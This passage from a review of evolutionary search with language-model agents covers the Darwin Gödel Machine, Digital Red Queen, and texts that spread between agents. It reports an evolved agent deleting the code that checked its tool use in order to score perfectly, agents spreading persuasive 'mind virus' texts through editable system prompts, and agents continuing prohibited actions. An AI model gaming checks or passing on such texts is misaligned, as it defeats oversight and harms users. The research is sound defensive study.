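| The original agent makes all the rewrites | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves tools for editing single lines or passages, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a language model pick the best.

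Without the archive, one bad rewrite made every later improvement harder. The archive also let a lineage continue after a temporary drop in score. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a search that always picked the best agent would have abandoned its lineage at the first drop. The traced lineage that led to EQU in Avida had similar drops.

When the original agent made all the rewrites, scores rose early but soon tapered off, and 32.5 per cent of new agents could still edit code. In the full system, where improved agents made the later rewrites, 51 per cent could. That is about 41 usable agents out of 80 instead of 26, so the improved agents may have helped both by breaking fewer of their copies and by writing better changes. Chance probably does not explain all of the difference between the versions. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot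 had an average final score of 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the researchers report no such figure for the other versions.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5 per cent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 1.2 to 1.3 points higher than the original when either Claude model ran it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of generality too, but a gain that small could easily be noise.

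Flaws were later found in the main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed that September. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gain from 20 to 50 per cent, because the first and last agents used the same model. The faulty tests are a bigger problem for detecting a plateau. A search that had learned to solve every problem correctly could still level off at around 84 per cent, because at least 82 of the 500 problems have faulty tests.

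The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50 per cent, well below that ceiling, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving in a longer run. Eighty rounds are too few to distinguish slow growth from a plateau. A score that rises by ten points each time the number of rounds doubles gains 30 points between rounds 10 and 80, but needs until round 640 to gain another 30. At the speed of the SWE-bench run, which took about two weeks, those 560 extra rounds would take about 14 weeks.

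### Gaming the measure

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to address a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool. To detect this, the agent's code recorded a marker whenever the agent actually used a tool, and a checking program looked for those markers in the model's text. An agent could score up to 2 points.

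After 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by recognising invented calls and removing them. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications in its line of descent. Against its instructions, it deleted the code that recorded the markers, so the checking program did not detect the fault, which remained. This happened even though the checking program was hidden from the agents during rewriting, and such cheating was more common when they could see it.

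This resembles the test-dependent behaviour in the Z80 soup, but it took far fewer generations. The cheat would have won on score alone, but the researchers recognised it by reading its code. They also knew that answers could leak in the main experiments, because o1 saw the hidden tests for tasks that an agent had failed. They inspected logs and modifications by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised the answers.

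Later systems changed what the search selects and what it can rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by the performance of an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants). This is close to Harris's lineage exponent, which also rates a program by what its descendants achieve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had fixed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, but Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls these two systems "fully open-ended", a description of what they can change rather than a measurement of continuing novelty.

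### AlphaEvolve and evolved merges

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, searches for programs that solve a problem the user chooses. The user supplies a function that scores each proposed program, and language models rewrite the higher-scoring ones. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) note in *Digital Red Queen* that AlphaEvolve has made discoveries in scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication.

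The problem stays the same throughout a run, so the gains can have a hard limit. For example, the standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications of numbers and a better one uses seven. Mathematicians have proved that six are not enough, so a search that reaches seven cannot reduce the number further. Users can then pose another problem, but the continuing novelty then comes partly from them.

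The company Sakana AI has applied evolutionary search to merged models. The search varies how much each parent model contributes, and a benchmark chosen by people scores the results. Merging by averaging has a particularly clear limit. If A, B and C are the weights of three parents, every average has the form

a·A + b·B + c·C, with a + b + c = 1

and an average of two such models has the same form. Merging an equal mixture of A and B with C in equal parts, for instance, gives proportions of ¼, ¼ and ½. However many generations the search runs, it never leaves this set. It has more room if each layer can have its own proportions, but three parents with 32 layers still allow only 64 independent choices, compared with billions of weights in ordinary training. Sakana AI's method can also run layers from different parents in a new order, which averaging cannot do. A merge may combine abilities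 that no parent had together, but once the search has found the best combination, further progress requires somebody to train new parents.

### Digital Red Queen

The Red Queen hypothesis in biology is that organisms must adapt continually just to keep up with rivals that are also adapting. Kumar and colleagues tested this idea in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Its programs, called warriors, share one memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and can overwrite each other's code. Certain instructions stop any thread that executes them, and a warrior dies when its last thread stops.

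At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share the available points equally. If two warriors compete for a total of 2 points and one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. In each round of the search, the language model GPT-4.1 mini rewrites warriors to do better against a set of opponents. The software sorts the warriors into a grid by how many threads they start and how much memory they use, and keeps only the best in each cell. This method, called MAP-Elites, protects unusual warriors from competition with the overall leader. The winner of the round then joins the opponents for the next round.

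Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of 1,000 rewrites against each of 294 human-written warriors. A warrior that the language model wrote without search beat only 1.7 per cent of the human warriors on average. The search found at least one program that beat the target warrior in 89 per cent of cases. But the typical evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28 per cent of the human warriors, since it had adapted to a single opponent.

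They then ran 96 searches over many rounds, each from a different starting warrior, and tested the winners against human-written warriors that had not been opponents in the searches. Winners from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these warriors. Winners from separate searches also came to perform more alike against each opponent, though their code remained as varied as before. Both changes in performance were gradual, and on the researchers' fitted curves, full convergence in behaviour would take an exponential number of rounds.

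The environment also changed less each round. A new warrior had to face all earlier winners, so the latest winner was one of two opponents in round 2 but one of ten in round 10. If each warrior faced only the previous winner, that winner would always be the whole environment, but the search would produce more cycles in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Extending the history from one opponent to ten reduced the number of these cycles by 77 per cent. A short history therefore gives more change, in Dolson and colleagues' terms, but not necessarily more novelty. Lengthening the history brings the search closer to a fixed task.

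| System | What varies | Who sets fitness | Does the environment change with the population? | Do gains level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Researchers, through a benchmark | No | Unclear after 80 rounds; soon, if the rewriter stays the same |
| AlphaEvolve | A program for one problem | The user's scoring function | No | Necessarily, if the problem has a best answer |
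| Evolved merges | Proportions and order of layers | Researchers, through a benchmark | No | Necessarily, with fixed parents and tests |
| Digital Red Queen | Warrior code | A scoring rule, applied to battles with earlier winners | Yes, but less each round | Generality rose; behaviour changed ever more slowly |

Sakana AI researchers worked on three of these four systems, so the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. By most definitions all four count as breeding, since people built the tests and the software does the copying.

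### Fixed environments and limited variation

Progress can plateau because the environment rewards no further improvement, or because the source of variation cannot produce the improvements it would reward. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparison runs, the original agent made all the rewrites, and progress tapered off at 39 per cent. The full system improved further on the same benchmark with the same language model, so the limit in the comparison run must have been the supply of useful variants.

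Digital Red Queen is closer to the opposite experiment, since it kept the language model the same while the opponents changed. Its search produced generalists, whereas single rounds had produced specialists. Dolson and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Lisa Soros's artificial world Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured circles that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their colour, and each settled creature alters the colours that later ones encounter. Soros removed several features in turn and found that change and novelty did not persist when new types no longer created new ways to qualify for reproduction.

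A population that can alter its environment does not necessarily build on the changes it makes. In *JaxLife*, agents can make the ground more or less fertile. Lu and colleagues saw them build a diagonal strip of productive land and travel along it, while their energy use rose sharply. Later the strip collapsed and energy use declined.

A fixed food supply does not guarantee a plateau either. In a long-running experiment that Dolson and colleagues discuss, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved for more than 60,000 generations under constant laboratory conditions. A curve that rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit best describes their fitness. In some populations, new types evolved that feed on substances released by other bacteria, so the bacteria had made part of their own environment. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot create resources for one another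 in this way, because each takes the benchmark separately.

These cases suggest that when one limit on a search is removed, the other becomes the constraint. Better rewriting brings a search closer to the highest score its benchmark allows, and changing the benchmark helps only as long as the source of variation can still produce candidates that do better on it.

### The habits of a language model

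Most random changes to Core War code break the program, and earlier evolutionary methods without language models worked well mostly in small versions of the game. A language model has learned patterns from working programs, so far more of its changes are worth testing, but it might keep repeating the same few ideas.

Digital Red Queen gives some evidence on this point. The variety of code across its 96 searches did not shrink. Kumar and colleagues measured variety crudely, by using a separate model to convert each warrior's code into a list of numbers. But those numbers also predicted 44 per cent of the variation in how general a warrior was, so they reflect something about what the code does as well as how it is written.

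The convergence in behaviour is harder to interpret. Core War may have one best general strategy, which any good search would approach. All the searches also used GPT-4.1 mini, so they may have converged partly on what that model tends to write. Running the same search with models from several developers, and with random mutation where feasible, would help distinguish these explanations.

Searches that used a language model to make changes still needed to protect diversity. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so that only one warrior survived at a time, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds. Without its archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine hardly improved. Cicala and colleagues, who used random mutation, also needed separate niches with some exchange between them to reach the harder tasks. Protecting diversity seems useful regardless of what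 makes the changes, and people designed the protection in all three systems.

The most informative control for a search with a language model would be a neutral shadow, a run with the same number of rewrites but with parents picked at random. It would show where the model's tendencies lead without selection. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues report one. Pilgrim and colleagues did include such a control for their markets, and rewriting alone seemed to improve accuracy, so these tendencies may help for a while. Only much longer runs would show whether they eventually limit the search.

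Both searches also relied on models much weaker than today's, and a plateau that depends on the model may disappear with a new one. Changing from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet raised the evolved SWE-bench agent's score from 50.0 to 59.5 per cent with no further rewrites. That gain came from outside the search, from Anthropic training a better model. People constantly supply AI development as a whole with new models, tasks and users. In that respect it resembles the global economy, which Bedau speculated might belong in his unbounded class. A plateau in one automated search is therefore poor evidence that AI development will level off, and a search might stall without these inputs even if AI has progressed rapidly.

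## Parasites in digital ecologies and text that spreads between agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each coding agent separately, so no agent can live off another. Tierra's programs shared one memory and could run each other's code, and parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In later experiments, researchers have got language-model agents to pass texts from one to the next, and some of these researchers call the texts viruses or parasites. The texts spread by using their hosts, but that alone doesn't mean they evolve as Tierra's parasites did.

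### How one flipped bit made a parasite

Organisms in Tierra find parts of their own code by searching for markers, short patterns of instructions that have no other function. The ancestor has one marker at the start of its copying code and another at the end of its whole program, and the two differ by a single bit. Ray describes a mutation that flips this bit in the first marker, so the organism's search for its own end stops at the copying code. The organism then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only those 45.

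The offspring has no copying code, so it cannot reproduce alone. But it searches for that code a few hundred instructions beyond its own block, and if it finds a neighbour's copying code there, it runs that code. It uses its own processor time to do this, so it harms the neighbour only by competing with it.

This mutation is more likely than it sounds. The ancestor has 400 bits, and at Tierra's rate of copying errors, this particular bit flips in one of every 5,000 to 12,500 copies. That is one such copy for every 4 to 10 million instructions executed, and random flips in the rest of the memory add more.

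The parasites could not take over completely because, when hosts became rare, most parasites had no copying code within reach. Their searches failed, the reaper killed them for their errors, and the hosts recovered. In some runs, 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance to parasites. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame that resistance, though fourteen of its close relatives could not.

Other hosts, called "hyperparasites", exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copying code, the code keeps control of the parasite's processor and loads the hyperparasite's own location and length into it. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction.

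Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray switched off mutation and started a population with hosts of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he added one kind of parasite, 15 host sizes remained after 35 million instructions.

### What parasites needed, and what Avida added

Ray made parasites possible by letting organisms execute each other's code, though he did not design them. Without that, the 45-instruction program would have left no offspring. Parasites also relied on jumps that search for markers, because a jump to a fixed address would rarely land on a neighbour's copying code. They did best when every organism received equal bursts of processor time, which favour short programs.

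Avida normally lacks the first of these features. Researchers have to add parasites as a separate kind of organism, and *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, or vice versa. Avida therefore cannot show how parasites originate. It is better suited to measuring how parasites affect their hosts, because an experimenter can run the same population with and without them.

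Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, ran 50 populations of hosts with parasites and 50 without. A host obtained resources by computing any one of nine logic functions, and harder functions gave no extra resources. A parasite could infect a host if both computed at least one function in common, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. EQU, the hardest function, evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of those without.

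A host could escape its parasites by switching to a function they did not compute. But the parasites accumulated functions until many computed four or five, so a host that returned to an old function was likely to meet a parasite that could still infect it. This prevented an endless cycle between two easy functions, and most of the unused functions were harder.

Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling how the parasites changed. In one set of runs, they fixed the mix of parasites as it was halfway through an earlier run. In another, they replayed the changes from an earlier run, so the parasites varied over time but did not respond to the hosts. In both cases, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved in response to them. Hosts that had evolved with parasites were also easier to change. Mutations that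 swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in them as in hosts that had evolved alone.

The experiment is strong evidence that parasites can drive adaptation without graded rewards. But the result depends on the infection rule, under which the function that feeds a host also exposes it to parasites. The parasites also died out in 12 of the 50 populations.

### Texts that agents pass on

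When an agent reads a message, the message enters the same stream of text as the agent's own instructions. The agent's model may then follow the message, including a request to pass it on. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarises two demonstrations of this from 2024, both in simulated groups of agents. Agent Smith spread a manipulated image from one agent's memory to other agents as they interacted in pairs, and Prompt Infection spread text between agents.

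In some of these early attacks, the surrounding software did much of the copying by storing every incoming message word for word in the agents' shared memory. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied texts that spread by persuasion instead. Their first setting was a team of six agents working on a software project. They instructed one agent to promote an idea and allowed it only to send messages. After 30 turns, they counted another agent as infected if its own memory file clearly advocated the idea.

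Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. A text promoting AI supremacy over humans infected agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to infect the rest.

The second setting tested longer chains. Two agents met briefly, and the software then erased their conversation, leaving only their files. Each newly infected agent then met a clean one, for up to ten hops. Papadopoulos and colleagues found texts that kept spreading at a nearly constant rate over the whole chain, including some that made agents carry out a harmful action.

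Agents passed a text on more often when they stored it in an editable file that supplied part of their system prompt. In the tests with action texts, 88 per cent of infected agents had stored the text there, and these agents passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings. The other 12 per cent had stored it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17 per cent of meetings. When they failed to pass it on, it was usually because they never mentioned it. Permission to edit their own system prompts thus helped agents spread these texts, roughly as permission to execute a neighbour's code helped Tierra's parasites reproduce.

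A short warning in the system prompt about self-spreading ideas stopped the infection entirely. It still worked after the researchers tried to breed texts that could overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text. Agents with tasks to do were less likely to spread a text, mostly because the tasks distracted them. Resistance also varied between models, and general ability did not predict it. In the chains, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely.

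Wu and colleagues measured a different kind of susceptibility. They gave agents the record of an unfinished task in which an earlier session had begun something prohibited, and told them to continue. Across 20 scenarios and four model set-ups, agents carried out the prohibited action in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. This suggests that an agent that would rarely start such a plan may still continue one. But the record looked like the agent's own earlier work, which is probably more persuasive than a message from a stranger. Wu and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a chain of infections.

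### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise spread with the reproduction number R, the average number of others that one infected individual goes on to infect. Suppose that an infected agent sends 4 messages per step, that recipients take up the text 10 per cent of the time, and that the agent keeps the text for 5 steps. Then

R = 4 × 0.10 × 5 = 2

and each generation of infections is twice as large as the last, as long as clean agents are easy to find. A filter that stops 60 per cent of the messages reduces R to 0.8. Clearing the agents' files after 2 steps instead of 5 has the same effect. With R at 2, one infected agent leads to about 1,000 new infections in the tenth generation. With R at 0.8, the expected size of the whole outbreak, including the first agent, is only

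1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

so a defence does not have to be perfect.

*AgentWorm* (2026) uses this kind of arithmetic to project an outbreak from attack tests. With five contacts per cycle, a success rate of 84 per cent for the most compliant model gives 4.2 new infections per cycle, and 40 per cent for the most cautious one gives 2. If people clean 5 per cent of the infected agents in each cycle, and cleaned agents can catch the text again, the projected share of infected agents settles at

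1 − ln(1/0.95) / ln(1 + 2) ≈ 95%

even for the cautious model. By the same formula, people would have to clean two thirds of the infected agents in every cycle to end the outbreak. Nobody observed such an outbreak, however. The tests covered chains of at most five hops, and the projection assumes that people respond only by cleaning agents at a constant rate. If they added an effective warning to the system prompt, the success rate would itself fall.

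*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced infections through simulated groups of agents. The median time between one agent's infection and an infection it caused in another was 10 time steps, whichever model the agents used. This was mainly because of how often the schedule gave each agent a turn. A few agents caused most of the infections. In one run, 20 of the 23 infected agents belonged to the lineage of a single starting agent.

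Such uneven spreading makes outbreaks less predictable. In the usual statistical model, an infected agent infects nobody with probability

(1 + R/k)^(−k)

where a small k means that a few agents cause most infections. If R is 2 and k is 0.3, 54 per cent of infected agents infect nobody, and an outbreak from a single agent dies out by itself 74 per cent of the time. If all agents were equally infectious, it would die out only 20 per cent of the time. A text that fails several times in a real network could therefore still have an R above 1.

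### Records from real networks and users

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined its posts and found several attempts to spread texts of this kind, but no evidence that any had been very successful. They then built a small imitation of the network, in which agents could spread a text only by posting it. Their breeding method failed there, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and partly because unrelated posts diluted the text. The only version with moderate success relied partly on ordinary malware. These results agree with what they saw on Moltbook, but a search of one network could have missed a text that spread slowly or in an unfamiliar form.

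In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wu and colleagues take this as a reason to study contagion but do not claim that contagion occurred. The agents might have learned of the board from one another, found it independently, or found it through something their tasks had in common. Message counts cannot distinguish these explanations, so one would have to trace what each agent read before it acted.

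The evidence about chatbot users is weaker still. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes AI "personas" that she noticed while reading hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly more. The personas mostly began in conversations with ChatGPT 4o and became common around April 2025. They talked about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas, and "spores", files meant to restore a particular one. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model and found that about half worked.

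Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, and she gives no systematic counts or comparison group. She calls most of the personas parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs, but also says many cases seemed harmless. One reader of the post suggested that users who spread these texts may think they are helping a fellow sentient being, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism.

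The resemblance between the personas is not good evidence of copying either. The texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred also came to share a vocabulary of resonance, mirrors and persistence, largely regardless of the idea they promoted. Language models may tend to write this way about spreading ideas or about themselves. If so, two similar personas could arise without one descending from the other.

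### Comparing the parts

If there is a parasite in these cases, it is the text. *Persona Parasitology* argues that, for Lopez's personas, the pattern of information gets copied and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly even if the text behind it spread in ways that harmed its users.

| | Tierra | Avida | Text between agents | Personas carried by users |
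|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared machinery | A neighbour's copying code | The host's processor time | The agent's model and files | Chatbots, users and websites |
| Cost to the host | Competition only | 80 per cent of processor time | From almost none to abandoned tasks and damaged files | Disputed, and nobody has measured it |
| Heritable variation | Copying errors | Copying errors | Rewording, which later agents pass on | Likely, but not measured |
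| Selection | Through survival and copying | Through survival and copying | Mostly by experimenters | Not shown |
| Host resistance | Evolved | Evolved | From training, warnings and filters | From changes to models and moderation |

The analogy is strongest for shared machinery. This route may be harder to close in agents than in Tierra. Ray could have stopped organisms from executing each other's code without preventing them from reproducing, but agents that work together have to read each other's messages. Developers can still limit what a message can change, for instance by making the system prompt read-only.

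In Tierra and Avida, resistance had to arise by mutation and then spread as resistant hosts outbred the others, whereas a developer can add a warning to every AI agent at once. This gives defenders an advantage, but if all those agents run on the same model, a text that overcomes the warning in one of them will probably overcome it in the rest.

Text also tolerates changes better than ordinary software does. Ray thought that real machine code was too brittle to evolve, because almost any random change would break it. A reworded request usually still makes sense to a language model, so text can vary a lot and still spread.

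### Evidence of evolution

The chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues show this variation. In several, agents retold the message in their own words, and its original idea faded while its infection rate stayed the same. One text began by claiming that AI agents depend on American technology, but some hops later it was about their dependence on a type of processor and operating system. Another lost its position on AI rights but kept its request to recognise the next agent as a mind.

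Such changes are heritable, but they don't have to result from selection. Agents tended to reword the texts into something more acceptable to them, which would shift the content even if every version spread equally well. This shift belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The chains did contain one simple form of selection, because a version that no longer made agents pass it on went no further. This selection preserves the ability to spread but doesn't necessarily improve it.

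Most of the improvement came from breeding, in which Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model rewrite the texts, tested how well each version spread over a few agents, and kept the best. Many successful texts came to include instructions to copy them word for word, which kept their content intact over more hops between agents. As in Hintze's frozen populations, selection for reliable copying reduced the variation that further evolution would need.

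Papadopoulos and colleagues also report "some evidence" that texts adapted through selection during longer runs. This is the most direct evidence so far that such texts can evolve without a breeder, but it comes from one artificial network with few kinds of agents. Researchers could test it by letting early and late versions of a text compete in fresh agents, and by comparing the late versions with those from a neutral control.

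Outside the laboratory, nobody has shown that one version of a text displaced another because it spread better. *Persona Parasitology* proposes a test for personas: if selection is strong, distinct strains should appear by late 2026, adapted to different ways of spreading, such as long private conversations or public posts. Personas that still look much alike by then would count against strong selection. The paper adds that the test is less decisive if few people are affected, since the personas would have gone through few generations.

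The number of copies also limits how fast a text can adapt to a defence. Suppose one new copy in 1,000 contains a heritable change that evades a filter. If the filter keeps R at 0.8, an outbreak from one agent produces four new copies on average, so a copy that evades the filter appears about once in 250 outbreaks. If R is 2, an outbreak that keeps growing produces about 1,000 copies within nine generations, enough to include about one that evades the filter on average.

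## Selection experiments on cooperation and selfishness

Tierra's parasites gained by harming other organisms, and texts that spread between agents can do the same. But organisms also evolve to help one another, even when helping lowers their own fitness, so Hendrycks's expectation that AI agents will be selfish does not follow from selection alone. Biologists can say fairly exactly when such helping evolves.

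### Hamilton's rule

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* calls an act altruistic if it raises the recipient's fitness and lowers the helper's own. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that altruism becomes more common if

r · b − c > 0

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same variant as the helper.

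A simple case in which everyone has one partner shows where the rule comes from. The partner is a copy of oneself with probability r, and otherwise a random member of the population, in which a share p are helpers. Helpers receive help with probability r + (1 − r)p, and everyone else with probability (1 − r)p. The difference is r, so helpers receive an extra r · b on average and give up c.

If helpers make up 10 per cent of the population, b is 3, c is 1 and r is 0.5, helpers gain 0.65 on average and non-helpers gain 0.15, so helping spreads. If r is 0.25 instead, helpers lose 0.025 while non-helpers gain 0.225, and helping dies out. When partners are random, r is zero and helping can't spread, however large the benefit to the recipient.

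*Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) points out that biologists use several versions of Hamilton's rule. The most general version is always true, so no experiment can refute it. Others need assumptions, such as weak selection. To test the rule usefully, researchers therefore have to fix r, b and c in advance and then see what evolves, which is very hard to do with animals.

### Robots that share food

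*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) used simulated robots. Groups of eight robots had 60 seconds to push food items to a white wall. Each robot's genome was the 33 weights of its neural network. The network steered the wheels and determined whether the robot kept a reward of c for each item or gave it up so that the other seven robots shared a reward of b equally.

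The researchers controlled relatedness (r) by cloning. In a group of six clones and two unrelated robots, for example, a robot and a random groupmate are clones in 30 of 56 cases, so r is about 0.54. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and let 20 populations evolve for 500 generations under each combination. Each population had 200 groups, and robots with higher fitness contributed more genomes to the next generation.

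Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b, and rare whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of 50 per cent, but individual populations diverged widely, as one would expect if selection favoured neither behaviour.

The rule held even though the networks broke some of the assumptions behind its simpler versions, such as that mutations have weak effects. In the two treatments that Waibel and colleagues examined, more than 40 per cent of single mutations changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. However, the researchers had designed the experiment so that costs and benefits added up. A gift was worth the same however many other robots shared, which is often not true in nature or in business.

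*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar contrast in pairs of robots. Robots that always worked with clones of themselves evolved to help. Robots with random partners helped less often than they would have by chance, so they had evolved to avoid helping. The same method of selection can make neural networks evolve to help or to avoid helping, depending on their partners.

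### Recognising other helpers

If helping is advantageous only when the recipients also help, selection should favour organisms that can recognise helpers. *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) tested this in Avida by adding instructions that let an organism give energy to a neighbour. Each gift took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, and an organism could make at most 100 gifts. The researchers ran each experiment 50 times.

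When organisms could give energy to random neighbours or to their parents and offspring, they evolved to make almost all of their 100 possible gifts to these relatives. Selection worked against random gifts, although each created ten times as much energy as it used. The researchers then added an instruction for giving to neighbours whose 100-instruction genomes differed from the donor's by fewer than 15 changes. The new instruction picked out similar organisms more accurately, since about a third of gifts to relatives had gone to organisms that differed by more than that. Organisms now made about 90 gifts each to genetically similar neighbours and fewer than 10 to relatives.

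Biologists use the term "green beard" for a gene that gives its carrier a visible marker and makes it help others with the marker. Clune and colleagues let organisms give only to neighbours that carried the green-beard instruction and had used it at least once. They were surprised that this method did worse than giving based on genetic similarity, because it should have been the most accurate.

An organism had to give only once to qualify for gifts from others. If everyone else gives twice, an organism that gives once receives as much as they do but gives half as much. Selection therefore reduced giving to the minimum. When the researchers raised the requirement to 25, 50 or 100 gifts, organisms evolved to give about that many and hardly any more. Green beards won only when the requirement was 100 gifts, or when organisms gave only to those that gave exactly as often as they did, so a marker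 protects generosity only if it shows how much its carrier gives.

This weakness would also affect agents that cooperated with anyone who carried a cooperative label. But software has an advantage over most organisms, because a program can compare two files exactly. If an operator let agents compare their weights and prompts, the agents could identify partners likely to behave as they did.

### Copying individuals or copying teams

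The result also depends on whether selection copies successful individuals or successful groups. Suppose that agents work in teams of five. Each helper gives up 1 point, and its four teammates receive 3 points between them. In a team of five helpers, everyone ends up with 2 points. If one member is a free rider, it gets 3 points and the four helpers get 1.25 each. A developer who copies the highest-scoring individual will choose the free rider, while one who copies the highest-scoring team will choose the five helpers, because they average 2 points and the mixed team only 1.6.

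Experiments on animals confirm that selecting groups can work. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes how Wade bred flour beetles by choosing whole groups. After nine rounds of selection, groups bred to have many beetles averaged 178, and those bred to have few averaged 20. *Suicidal selection* reports that digital organisms in Avida can evolve to kill themselves for the benefit of their relatives.

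Relatedness (r) between two AI agents depends on how similar they are compared with the rest of the population. If all agents run on the same weights, only the parts that vary, such as their prompts, affect relatedness. In a population with models from several companies, however, two copies of one model could resemble clones, with r close to 1. Selection could then favour help between them even when it reduces the helper's own fitness. Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect the same help for people, because they do not carry the variants that selection would spread.

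### A market that never priced accuracy

In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets, the twenty agents could not directly help or harm one another. When an agent went bankrupt, a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaced its own. Each round, all agents received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking switched off, so the model had to write any intermediate steps in its output.

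Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer at all. In the first market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the second, wrong answers cost nothing but each token of output cost 1. An agent with accuracy a that wrote t tokens therefore had an average profit per round of

100 − 500 · (1 − a)

in the first market, and

100 − t

in the second. To avoid losing money, it had to answer 80 per cent of the problems correctly in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. The typical starting agent, with an accuracy of 37 per cent and about 310 tokens per answer, lost over 200 units per round in either market and went bankrupt after about five rounds.

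The table gives averages over the ten runs of each market and the ten runs of the neutral control. In the control, nobody paid or charged the agents, and the program replaced two of them at random each round.

| | Fines for wrong answers | Charge per token | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
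| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

By the end, the average agent in the first market made a profit of about 70 units per round. The average agent in the second market was still losing 60, so selection for shorter answers had not finished. Selection had also been harsher there. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from just one of the twenty founders. Some lineages die out by chance, however, and even the neutral control lost about two thirds of its lineages.

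Surviving prompts in the first market included advice such as "Double-check your calculations", and one in the second market read "Silence is mandatory". The agents were not told how they would be paid or that they could go bankrupt, received no feedback, and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the payment rule either. Strategic planning by the agents therefore cannot explain the results.

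### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell sharply in the second market, even though it had no effect on an agent's profit, because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which tend to change together because they have a common cause. A prompt that discouraged the model from writing also discouraged it from working through the problem. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and it was similar in both markets and in the neutral control, so it came from the model rather than from selection.

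The Price equation shows how selection reaches the second trait. The selection term for accuracy A is its covariance with fitness f, divided by mean fitness. If only token use T affects fitness, and each token lowers it by the same amount k, then

Cov(A, f) = −k · Cov(A, T)

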